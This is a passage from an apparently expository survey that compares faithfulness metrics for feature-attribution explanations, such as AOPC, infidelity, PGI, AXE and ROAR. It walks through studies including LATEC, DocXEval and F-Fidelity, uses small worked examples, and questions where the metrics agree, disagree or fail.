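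| Faithfulness and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't measure the same underlying quantity. That seems right, but they may have misread the signs of some correlations. A lower AOPC score is better when the least relevant pixels are perturbed first, so this score should correlate negatively with metrics that agree with it. The paper doesn't mention reversing the sign. If the sign wasn't reversed, the small negative correlations for Faithfulness show weak agreement, although the paper presents them as a conflict. SHAP's correlation of 0.77 between the two versions of AOPC then shows strong disagreement, because SHAP mostly did well by one version on the images where it did badly by the other. Fragile predictions would also produce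 this pattern, since they raise both scores.

Averages over all 10,000 images test more directly whether metrics rank methods alike. On these averages, the two versions of AOPC gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, Gradient x Input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP was third and Gradient x Input came last.

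Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. First, an edge detector marks flat areas such as sky as irrelevant, and painting over a flat area removes little information. Second, SHAP and Gradient x Input give some pixels negative attributions, so the pixels they rank as "least relevant" are those that count against the predicted class. Removing these pixels should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images and could barely rise further. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

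The study covers one network and one dataset, and the researchers present it only as an illustration that metrics can be inconsistent. They skipped test-retest reliability because they considered the methods and the model deterministic. But runs with random replacement colours are not deterministic, and repeating them would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

### Different versions of one metric

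Even metrics with the same name can give different results. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, surveyed 17 toolkits containing 86 metrics. Infidelity was available in four toolkits, more than any other metric. They ran it on one handwritten digit in three of them, along with the inventors' original code, using the default settings:

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
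|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Lower scores are better. The attributions were identical in each row, and Le and colleagues trace the differences to the default perturbations. Infidelity squares its errors, so the size of the perturbation has a large effect. In the three-feature example, Gradient x Input has a squared error of 0.01 if the perturbation changes feature a by 0.1, and 1 if it changes a by 1.

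All four implementations ranked the three methods in the same order, but the gaps between scores were very different. Saliency's score was about 209 times GradientShap's in Quantus but only 1.05 times in Captum, so a Captum user could reasonably call the two methods a tie. The matching order is also weak evidence of agreement, because the comparison used only one image and two random rankings of three methods match one time in six.

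Le and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different toolkits and ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings. Comparisons within one toolkit remain useful.

Two other studies compared versions of the same metric on more data. When Tomsett and colleagues changed only the replacement colour in AOPC, the two versions had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) rewrote several metrics to use ranks instead of raw attributions, and tested them on three credit datasets with LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains predictions with if-then rules. The rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.72 to 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.56 to 0.78 for complexity. Two metrics with different formulas probably won't agree much more closely than these versions did.

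### LATEC: 20 metrics and 17 attribution methods

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison, LATEC. They evaluated 17 methods with 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. Three of the methods compute importance from a transformer's attention weights. The data were three datasets each of images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's surface), with three networks for each dataset.

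Klein and colleagues measured disagreement by the spread of ranks. Each metric ranks all the methods, and the standard deviation of one method's ranks shows how far the metrics disagree about it. These are some of the faithfulness ranks on images:

| Method | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel-Flipping | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Standard deviation (all 11 metrics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
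| LIME | 14 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 2.9 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6.0 |

LRP Attention's rank varied more across the metrics than it would have if the ranks were random, since random ranks between 1 and 17 have a standard deviation of about 4.9.

Klein and colleagues then used Levene's test to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ones. On images, they did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP methods, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Gradient x Input and two other methods.

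A test on three or six ranks can easily miss real agreement, so the 27% doesn't mean that the metrics were random the rest of the time. Most faithfulness metrics ranked Kernel SHAP near the bottom, but that agreement isn't very reassuring. Kernel SHAP was run with only 10 samples per image, and metrics that agree on a clearly bad method may still be unable to separate two good ones.

#### Disagreement that isn't noise

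The rankings generally stayed similar across datasets and networks of the same data type. If two metrics each give a stable ranking but those rankings differ, more data won't make them agree.

The clearest example is the point clouds, where Pixel-Flipping, Deletion and three other faithfulness metrics rank the three attention methods in the last three places out of 14, while ROAD and Sufficiency rank them in the first three. Like Pixel-Flipping and Deletion, ROAD removes features in order of importance, so the disagreement may come partly from what replaces them.

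The published ranks are complete enough to calculate correlations between metrics:

| Pair of metrics | All 14 methods | Without the attention methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping and ROAD | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| Pixel-Flipping and infidelity | −0.77 | −0.54 |

Without attention methods, Pixel-Flipping and ROAD would have shown moderate agreement. The correlation between metrics therefore depends on which attribution methods a researcher includes.

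#### Agreement that may be wrong

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly on images, which made Klein and colleagues suspicious. Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored as complex, although to a person they look like a few compact patches. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other, so they are probably wrong in the same way.

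Another case of perfect agreement is probably an error. On the medical scans, Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation ranked all 17 methods in the same order. The ranks of thirteen methods also follow the order of the results table, apart from one swapped pair. Real scores would hardly ever produce this pattern. Most likely, many scores were tied or missing, and the code sorted the methods by their place in the list.

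#### What Klein and colleagues propose

They object to the common practice of averaging normalised scores from a few metrics, because a single outlier metric can distort such a small average. They propose these steps instead:

1. Use many metrics for each property.
2. For each metric, take the median score on each combination of dataset and network, average the medians, and rank the methods.
3. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks, and look at the individual metrics where the standard deviation is high.

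The standard deviation is the most useful addition. It shows that LRP Attention's faithfulness ranks on images vary widely, which is not apparent from their respectable mean of 7.5.

The mean rank still depends on which metrics are included. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked 1 on both Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, two robustness metrics. It ranked 11, 12 and 12 on OpenXAI's three relative stability metrics, and 13 on a sixth metric. Its mean rank is 8.3, but it would be 6.7 if the three stability metrics, which share most of their formula, were counted as one.

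### DocXEval: strong agreement among related metrics

A more recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found much more agreement. It tested 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models that read receipts, forms and other documents, then calculated rank correlations between the rankings that the metrics produced.

The faithfulness metrics AOPC, ABPC, Sufficiency, Faithfulness Estimate and Faithfulness Correlation correlated strongly with each other. Sensitivity-N correlated moderately with them (around 0.5 to 0.65). Monotonicity Correlation correlated only weakly with Faithfulness Estimate. Infidelity and Monotonicity correlated with none of the others.

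Some of the strong agreement comes from overlap in how the metrics are computed. ABPC is the area between two curves, one from removing the most important features first and one from removing the least important first. AOPC uses the first of these curves. Sufficiency starts from an empty document and adds features back, most important first, which produces the same altered documents as removing the least important first. So these three metrics use only two sets of altered documents. All five metrics also use the same replacement for a removed word or image patch.

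Sensitivity-N and Faithfulness Correlation both remove random groups of features and compare the change in output with the summed attributions. But Sensitivity-N averages the squared error, while Faithfulness Correlation ignores scale. Removing one feature at a time from the three-feature model gives these results:

| Attribution | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity-N (lower is better) |
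|---|---|---|
| Gradient x Input (1, 4, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| The same list, doubled (2, 8, −1) | 1 | 5.75 |
| Gradient (2, 1, −0.5) | 0.43 | 3.33 |

The doubled list beats Gradient on Faithfulness Correlation but loses to it on Sensitivity-N. This difference alone could keep the correlation between the two metrics well below 1, even without noise.

The results for Infidelity and Monotonicity have a simpler explanation. Their scores varied too little between methods to correlate with those of other metrics, even if the metrics measure the same property. Monotonicity adds features from least to most important and gives a score of 1 only if the output never falls. With hundreds of words, the output nearly always falls at some point, so most scores were 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention.

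Saifullah and colleagues call both metrics unreliable for their setting, which is fair as long as the conclusion is limited to that setting. Their version of Infidelity adds noise directly to each input instead of replacing whole words or patches. In the XAI-Bench results described earlier, Infidelity's rankings agreed well with the true Shapley values on two of the three datasets.

DocXEval's complexity results also differ from LATEC's. In DocXEval, three complexity metrics correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66, but Effective Complexity had little or no correlation with them. In LATEC, Effective Complexity was one of the three metrics that agreed almost perfectly on images. DocXEval's version of Effective Complexity removes features and checks the model's output, whereas the other three metrics use only the attribution, so it probably shouldn't be in the same category.

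### What holds across the studies

| Study | Data | Attribution methods | Statistic | Result for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Small photographs | 4, plus an edge detector | Rank correlation across images | 0.00 to 0.34 between Faithfulness and AOPC, most relevant first |
| Le and colleagues | One handwritten digit | 3 | Order under four versions of infidelity | Same order, very different scores |
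| Klein and colleagues | Images, scans, point clouds | 17 (14 on point clouds) | Spread of ranks | Low for some methods, worse than random for others |
| *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* | Credit tables | 3 | Rank correlation across explanations | 0.72 to 0.80 between two versions of a metric |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Documents | 13 | Rank correlation between rankings of methods | Strong for five metrics, none for two |

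The studies' statistics aren't interchangeable. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether two metrics rank images similarly, while Saifullah and colleagues tested whether they rank methods similarly. Two metrics could rank methods identically on average and still correlate weakly across images. Rank correlations between methods also depend on how many methods are compared. Swapping two adjacent methods lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5 with three methods, but only to 0.99 with 13.

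Metrics generally agree when they alter the input in the same way, and often disagree when they differ in the order they remove features, what they replace them with or how they score the result. This fits the contrast between DocXEval, where most of the metrics share their settings, and LATEC, where the settings vary more. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that metrics also disagree on tabular data.

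Two papers can rank methods differently because their data differ, even when their metrics agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) scored explanations by how well a model's predictions could be rebuilt from them. On this same metric, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction for each value of a feature) when the features were independent, but did best on real data with dependent features.

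### What would count for or against using many metrics

The many-metrics view makes sense only if the metrics' rankings partly agree. One metric would be enough if all the rankings were the same, but if they had nothing in common, the metrics couldn't all be measuring faithfulness and there would be little reason to combine them.

The view would gain support if metrics with different removal orders, replacements and formulas kept ranking methods similarly, so that adding another metric rarely changed the order. DocXEval comes closest to showing this, but its metrics are too similar for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Models with known weights, where the correct attribution is clear, would provide a better test. If the combined ranking were closer to the truth there than a typical single metric's ranking, users would have a reason to trust it elsewhere.

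If groups of metrics still contradicted each other after researchers had removed the noise, that would count against the view, because the combined ranking would then depend on how many metrics of each kind a toolkit included. This happens with the attention methods on point clouds. Their mean faithfulness ranks are near the middle, at 8.0, 8.7 and 8.9 out of 14, but only one of the 33 individual ranks behind those means is an 8 or a 9.

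This is a strong argument against averaging the metrics but not against running several of them. Someone using only Deletion would have dismissed the attention methods, someone using only ROAD would have chosen one of them, and neither would have learned that the metrics disagree. Klein and colleagues published all 378,000 scores, so other researchers can check how often adding a metric changes the ranking. They can't tell from the scores which ranking is correct, because LATEC includes no models with known explanations.

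## Can the metrics tell a good explanation from a bad one?

A researcher can check which of two conflicting metrics is right by testing both on pairs of explanations where one is already known to be better. A faithfulness metric should score the better explanation higher, and random scoring would do so half the time. This is close to a direct test of validity, but it depends on how the researcher knows which explanation is better. If a metric fails, its supporters can reply that the "better" explanation wasn't really better or, following Shanklin and colleagues, that the metric tests a different claim.

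### Shuffling correct explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr and colleagues at Capital One trained a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial data points with 24 features. They took the features' contributions, not the coefficients, as the correct explanation for each point. They then shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the points. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as this share rises from 0 to 1.

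| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ablation curve | How the model's performance changes as features are perturbed in order of importance | Fell steadily |
| Bottleneck distance | How far the overall shape of a set of explanations is from that of other sets | Hardly changed until more than half were shuffled |
| PGI | How far the prediction moves when the top features get noise | No steady trend |

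The three-feature model s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c shows why PGI was almost bound to fail. Suppose one applicant has the values (0.5, 4, 1) and another has (3, 1, 1). Feature b contributes most to the first applicant's score, and feature a contributes most to the second's. The table compares adding noise to the top feature, as PGI does, with setting that feature to zero.

| Explanations | Average movement with noise | Average drop when set to zero |
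|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's own | (0.08 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.12 | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 |
| Swapped | (0.16 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.12 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |

On a linear score, noise on a given feature has the same effect for everyone, so swapping explanations only changes the order in which PGI adds up the same numbers. Converting the score to a probability and sampling the noise can still shift PGI a little, but there is no reason for it to fall steadily.

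A supporter of PGI could reject the test by arguing that a correct explanation reports slopes, which are the same for every applicant, so shuffled contributions describe them no worse than unshuffled ones. That defence is consistent, but it means accepting that on such a model PGI can't detect whether a bank has sent one applicant's reasons to another.

The bottleneck distance has no comparable defence. Each set of explanations is scored by its average distance from the other sets, so sets that resemble the majority score best, and if there are only two sets, they always tie. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the metric does not define what makes an explanation good, and that a bad set would probably score best if most of the sets were bad.

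### PGI's changing winner

The same researchers also compared the metrics on four real datasets, where they had no graded set of explanations. They ran Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP with four baselines each, and added random explanations as a control. The rank correlations between the metrics showed little consensus, whichever of three formulas they used.

The appendix, however, lists the same top three explanations in the same order for the ablation score and PGI on all five datasets, including the artificial one. The bottleneck distance matches them in only four of those 15 places. Either the first two metrics rank the best explanations the same way and differ further down, or the appendix repeats one metric's results by mistake. If the lists are correct, the disagreement between those two metrics matters less to someone who only wants the best explanation than the correlations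 suggest.

PGI's winner also depends on its settings. On a dataset of emails with 57 features, Barr and colleagues varied k, the number of top features that get noise. They compared Integrated Gradients with each of the four baselines:

| Number of features with noise | Baseline with the highest PGI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Examples from the opposite class |
| 12 to 41 | A sample of the training data |
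| 42 or more | The median of each feature |

The ranking changed again when a "marginal" perturbation replaced the Gaussian noise. This normally means drawing new values from the feature's own distribution in the data. With Gaussian noise, random explanations beat Integrated Gradients with the median baseline at the k used for the comparison, even though that version wins at high k. No theory determines the right k, so a researcher could pick any of the three winners and truthfully report its score.

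The ablation score also depends on how it treats categorical features. When a category such as occupation is split into many yes-or-no columns, the model's performance doesn't fall steadily as features are perturbed. Treating those columns as a single feature brought the performance curve closer to the expected shape. Passing the shuffle test on one artificial dataset without categories therefore doesn't guarantee that the metric works on typical loan application data.

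### Adding noise by degrees

Selbæk and Hammer ran a larger test of this kind in 2026, on 13 real tabular datasets with four types of model. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how the feature's attribution changes with its value. Then they damaged the curves by adding noise in proportion to each curve's size or by shuffling the attributions among the feature's values. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score. The last row is their own metric, which is based on rebuilding the model's predictions from the curves.

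| Metric | Noise half the curve's size | Noise twice the curve's size | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Max-Sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 100% |

Adding noise to an explanation is unlikely to improve it, so the known ranking is fairly safe. The researchers point out one bias in the test, since it damages curves and their own metric uses curves. Even so, their metric did no better than Faithfulness Correlation.

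Sparseness and Complexity gave the damaged version the better score about two times in three, so taking a better score on either metric as a sign of a better explanation would usually have been wrong in this test. However, neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, and noise can make an attribution more concentrated.

A metric can pass this test without measuring faithfulness. Max-Sensitivity only measures stability, and it probably did well because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged. It would give a good score to a smooth curve that was completely wrong.

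Infidelity's failure on shuffled curves may say more about how it was applied. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling keeps the attributions' sizes and that infidelity is largely a test of size. They conclude that a metric which prefers a shuffled explanation isn't measuring faithfulness. But the standard formula expects slopes, and most of the explanations in this test report contributions. Take the model f = 2x with inputs of 1 and −1, whose contributions relative to the average input are 2 and −2. For a perturbation of 0.1, the output changes by 0.2 at both inputs:

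| Explanation | Predicted changes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contributions (2, −2) | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.08 |
| Swapped contributions (−2, 2) | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Zero for both | 0 and 0 | 0.04 |

In this example, infidelity doesn't distinguish the correct contributions from the swapped ones, and it gives a better score to an uninformative explanation. If the study used the standard formula, infidelity may also have passed the noise tests for the wrong reason, since noise tends to make attributions larger, which raises the error. A supporter of infidelity could fairly ask for a rerun with the version of the formula meant for contributions. The example doesn't explain why the shuffled curves scored better on infidelity instead of tying.

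### Two directions of the same test

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, ran a similar test on images, sensor readings and text. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an established attribution method, which gave six versions in a known order. They then ranked these versions with four metrics and applied each one in two ways, by removing the most important features and by keeping only those features.

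These are the rank correlations with the known order for two of the experiments. The signs for removal are reversed here so that 1 is perfect in every column.

| Metric | Photographs, removing | Photographs, keeping | Boiler sensors, removing | Boiler sensors, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| R-Fidelity | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
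| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The photographs are from CIFAR-100, with Grad-CAM as the starting method. When ROAR removed the important pixels, it ranked the six versions in almost exactly the wrong order, so the noisiest heatmap came out close to best. With a version of SmoothGrad as the starting method, ROAR's correlation on the same dataset was 0.66. On the boiler data, removing worked almost perfectly and keeping worked less well. A metric that passes on one type of data can therefore fail on another, and the formula can't be used to predict whether removing or keeping will work.

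F-Fidelity, the researchers' own metric, did best or tied for best in each of these columns, but they designed the test too. The known order also assumes that the starting explanation is good. If Grad-CAM had highlighted the wrong part of a photograph, adding noise might not have made the heatmap worse. But the same heatmaps produced a perfect ranking in the other direction, which suggests that they contained useful information.

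### Real methods against random numbers

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this kind of test into a single number, diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P( F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v )

For u, they ran a real attribution method on a text classifier, choosing at random from six variants of LIME, word omission, Gradient and Integrated Gradients. For v, they gave each word a random score between 0 and 1. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models (the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network).

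| Metric | What it checks | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as more important words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether removing a high-scoring word lowers the probability more | 66.9% | 71.0% |
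| Decision flip, fraction of words | How few top words need to go before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need less compute. Each runs the model at most five times per text, while Correlation and Monotonicity run it once per word, or about 193 times for the average film review in one of the datasets. But even the best metric failed to rank the real method higher in almost a quarter of the pairs.

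The result may partly reflect flaws in the attributions rather than the metrics, because nobody checked that the real method gave the better explanation in each pair. The paper proves that the resulting error in the measured diagnosticity is smaller than ε, the largest chance that the "better" explanation isn't better. If ε is 10%, the 76.7% could be wrong by up to 10 points. Nobody knows ε, and Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a simple model such as linear regression, where the right explanation is available.

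The last metric scores only 8.1% mainly because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the predicted class, so the metric usually gives both explanations the same score rather than scoring the random numbers higher. It could still rank methods correctly over thousands of texts, but it is nearly useless for judging a single explanation.

The choice of real methods also helps some metrics. Word omission scores each word by how far the probability falls without it, and the Correlation metric compares scores with exactly those probabilities, so word omission gets a perfect result by construction. Word omission accounts for about one pair in six. Leaving those pairs out would lower the Correlation metric's diagnosticity to about 60% for BERT and 65% for the convolutional network, if the code follows the printed formula.

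### Explanations that should get a perfect score

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used a stricter test in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They trained decision trees, which people can read directly, to predict a number from the circles, squares and crosses in artificial images. They treated the trees' explanations as perfect and checked whether four Quantus metrics gave them perfect scores.

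| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. This conclusion is too strong, because the "perfect" explanations are open to dispute. A decision tree shows which pixels it used for a prediction, but not how much each one mattered, so they had to invent a rule for that. They used impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each step.

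A pixel's impurity-based importance can differ from its effect on one prediction. Suppose a tree checks pixel a first and predicts 2 if it is off. If pixel a is on, the tree checks pixel b and predicts 10 if b is on and 0 if b is off. For an image with both pixels on, switching off pixel a lowers the output by 8, and switching off pixel b lowers it by 10. But if half the training images have pixel a on and nine in ten have pixel b on, pixel a has the higher impurity-based importance. A metric that correctly measured the effect of removing each pixel would then disagree with the "perfect" explanation.

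The expected score of 1 for Region Perturbation is also doubtful. The metric averages the drop in the model's output, so its best possible value depends on how far the output can drop. The labels in this experiment lie between about −0.92 and 0.92, and there is no reason a perfect explanation should produce an average drop of 1.

The fall in Faithfulness Correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss because the same rule produced the explanations on both backgrounds, although the trees were different. The fall suggests that the metric's score depends on the kind of image as well as on the explanation.

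### AXE: predicting the model's answer from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to metrics that alter the input at all, because the altered inputs may not resemble any real case. Their own metric, AXE, uses only real data and the model's predictions for it. It works as follows:

1. For one input, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
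2. Using only those features, find the k most similar inputs in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's answer for the input from the model's answers for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input, each time with that input's own top features.
5. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction matches the model's actual answer.

AXE is based on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. In the paper's example, the data form four clusters centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts "yes" whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) names the first feature, the point's nearest neighbours on that feature are all "yes", so AXE is about 1. If it names the second feature, the neighbours are a mixture of "yes" and "no", so AXE is about 0.5.

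PGI is zero for both explanations unless the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary, two units away. This is a weakness when a model gives only yes-or-no answers. OpenXAI uses probabilities, which usually change slightly even when the answer stays the same, so PGI is often better than this example suggests.

The printed AXE algorithm doesn't exclude an input from its own neighbours, so anyone who uses it should add that step. Otherwise, with k = 1, the nearest neighbour is normally the input itself, and every explanation gets a perfect score.

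### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

The main test of AXE used models that other researchers had designed to hide discrimination. Given data on real people, these models base their decisions on a protected feature such as race or sex, but they lead LIME or SHAP to highlight a harmless "foil" feature instead. Rawal and colleagues handwrote explanations, each naming one feature as the most important. A metric passed if it scored the explanation naming the protected feature above every explanation naming a foil.

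There were ten such models, on three datasets about credit and criminal justice:

| Metric | Failures out of 10 |
|---|---|
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |
| AXE | 0 |

The paper reports error rates of 50% for PGI and PGU combined and 0% for AXE. The combined figure hides a large difference between PGI and PGU. One of PGU's seven failures is a tie to three decimal places.

However, PGI benefited from a low pass mark. On one COMPAS model, PGI scored the protected feature 0.006 and the foil 0, which counted as a success. The remaining features averaged 0.067, although the model doesn't use them for real people either. If the protected feature also had to score higher than the average of the remaining features, PGI would fail on six of the ten models, counting one tie as a failure, and AXE would still pass on all ten.

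The correct explanation is known with unusual certainty here, because the models' designers chose which feature decides real cases. But a supporter of PGI could argue that the foil does affect these models when the input is unusual, and that PGI correctly reflects this. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) explicitly reject this argument in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They hold that an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data, and that evaluators should discount its behavior on other inputs. Their 100% success rate for AXE comes from the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

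Their assumption is reasonable for an audit of discrimination, which examines how the model treats real applicants. It suits other purposes less well. For example, an engineer who wants to know how the model will behave when a sensor breaks, or when customers start to behave differently, needs to consider unusual inputs.

AXE also assumes that the features that best predict the model's answer are the ones the model uses. This assumption fails when two features carry the same information. If a model uses race but not postcode, and postcode almost determines race, an explanation that lists postcode gets nearly the same AXE score as one that lists race. AXE can also give a low score to features the model does use. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither switch alone helps to predict the answer, so with n = 1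 AXE scores both at chance.

Rawal and colleagues criticise OpenXAI's agreement metrics because they would give an explanation the same score whether the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98). A similar criticism applies to AXE, which uses only the order of the attributions. AXE also ignores their signs, so an explanation in which high glucose lowers the risk of diabetes can score as well as one in which it raises the risk.

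A further comparison of AXE with OpenXAI's eight metrics, on four OpenXAI datasets, found that PGI and PGU ranked random explanations particularly well. This conflicts with OpenXAI's revised results, where random explanations had the lowest PGI on the HELOC logistic regression and the Pima neural network. The two studies combine results over different numbers of top features and may have used different versions of the code, so settling the disagreement would require a rerun.

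### Large faults and small differences

Faithfulness Correlation detected damaged explanations at least 94% of the time in Selbæk and Hammer's tests on tabular data, but in the MetaQuantus experiments it ranked methods on single images about as consistently as chance. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Selbæk and Hammer averaged each score over 200 data points, removed 30% of the features at a time, and compared an intact explanation with a clearly damaged one. MetaQuantus compared established methods, which may differ only slightly in quality, with each other on one image at a time.

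Most of these tests check whether a metric rates a nearly worthless explanation as poor, which is much easier than ranking SHAP against Integrated Gradients. A harder test would use explanations that are all fairly good but differ by a known amount. Baer and colleagues made heatmaps of this kind for their user study, but didn't score them with metrics that remove or perturb features.

Before trusting a metric, users can run the easier test on their own model by shuffling the attributions among the inputs, as Barr and colleagues did, and scoring them again. This is a stricter control than random numbers because the shuffled attributions have realistic sizes and patterns but are paired with the wrong inputs. If the score hardly changes, the metric can't support claims about individual predictions, though it may still be informative about the model as a whole.

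## How removing features distorts the scores

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted the early pixel-removal tests because the altered images might be unlike any the network was trained on. The same doubt applies to most faithfulness metrics. An image network usually needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another.

### Two explanations for the same drop

Suppose a network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a goldfinch. An attribution highlights the yellow breast, and when a metric blacks out those pixels, the confidence falls to 20%. The breast may have been the network's main evidence, in which case the attribution deserves a good score. But the network may have reacted to the black patch itself, and a patch of the same size in the sky might have lowered its confidence just as much. The metric can't distinguish these explanations because it measures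 only the drop of 75 percentage points.

A patch that looks empty to a person can still affect a network's prediction. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested images that contained only replacement values. For most kinds of replacement, the network still confidently predicted a class.

When pixels are removed from an image, most of the drop in a model's accuracy can come from the image no longer resembling those the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify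 the images.

How much removing features disrupts a network also depends on its training. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two networks with the same architecture. The one trained on heavily altered images still predicted the right class with confidence when much of a picture was replaced with a flat colour, but the other didn't. A person can't tell by looking which replacement is harmless for a given model.

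### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which gives the network a chance to get used to the holes:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over.
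4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A faster fall means a better attribution method.

On three large image datasets, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Using SmoothGrad to average the attributions over noisy copies of each image didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random.

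The obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one the attribution explains. In the earlier table, C and D are exact copies of A and B. If a model uses only A and B, a correct attribution ranks those two first. When ROAR removes them, the retrained model learns to use C and D, and accuracy stays at 100%, the worst possible score for the attribution. Removing two features at random would score better on average, because a third of the time it would remove both copies of the same feature and lower the accuracy.

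Hooker and colleagues concede both points. They suggest removing features at several levels and looking for the sharp fall in accuracy when the last copy is removed. They also argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very likely used the removed features.

Their own check on artificial data shows the limits of this defence. Only four of the 16 features contained information about the label, and the researchers ranked the other 12 first to represent the worst possible explanation. When they removed features in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features. They took this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a noise term, so the other 12 are suppressors like the noise sensor in the earlier example, and a linear model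 will generally use them to cancel the noise. Removing them therefore harms the original model. ROAR correctly shows that the data contain enough information without them, but it doesn't measure whether the original model used them.

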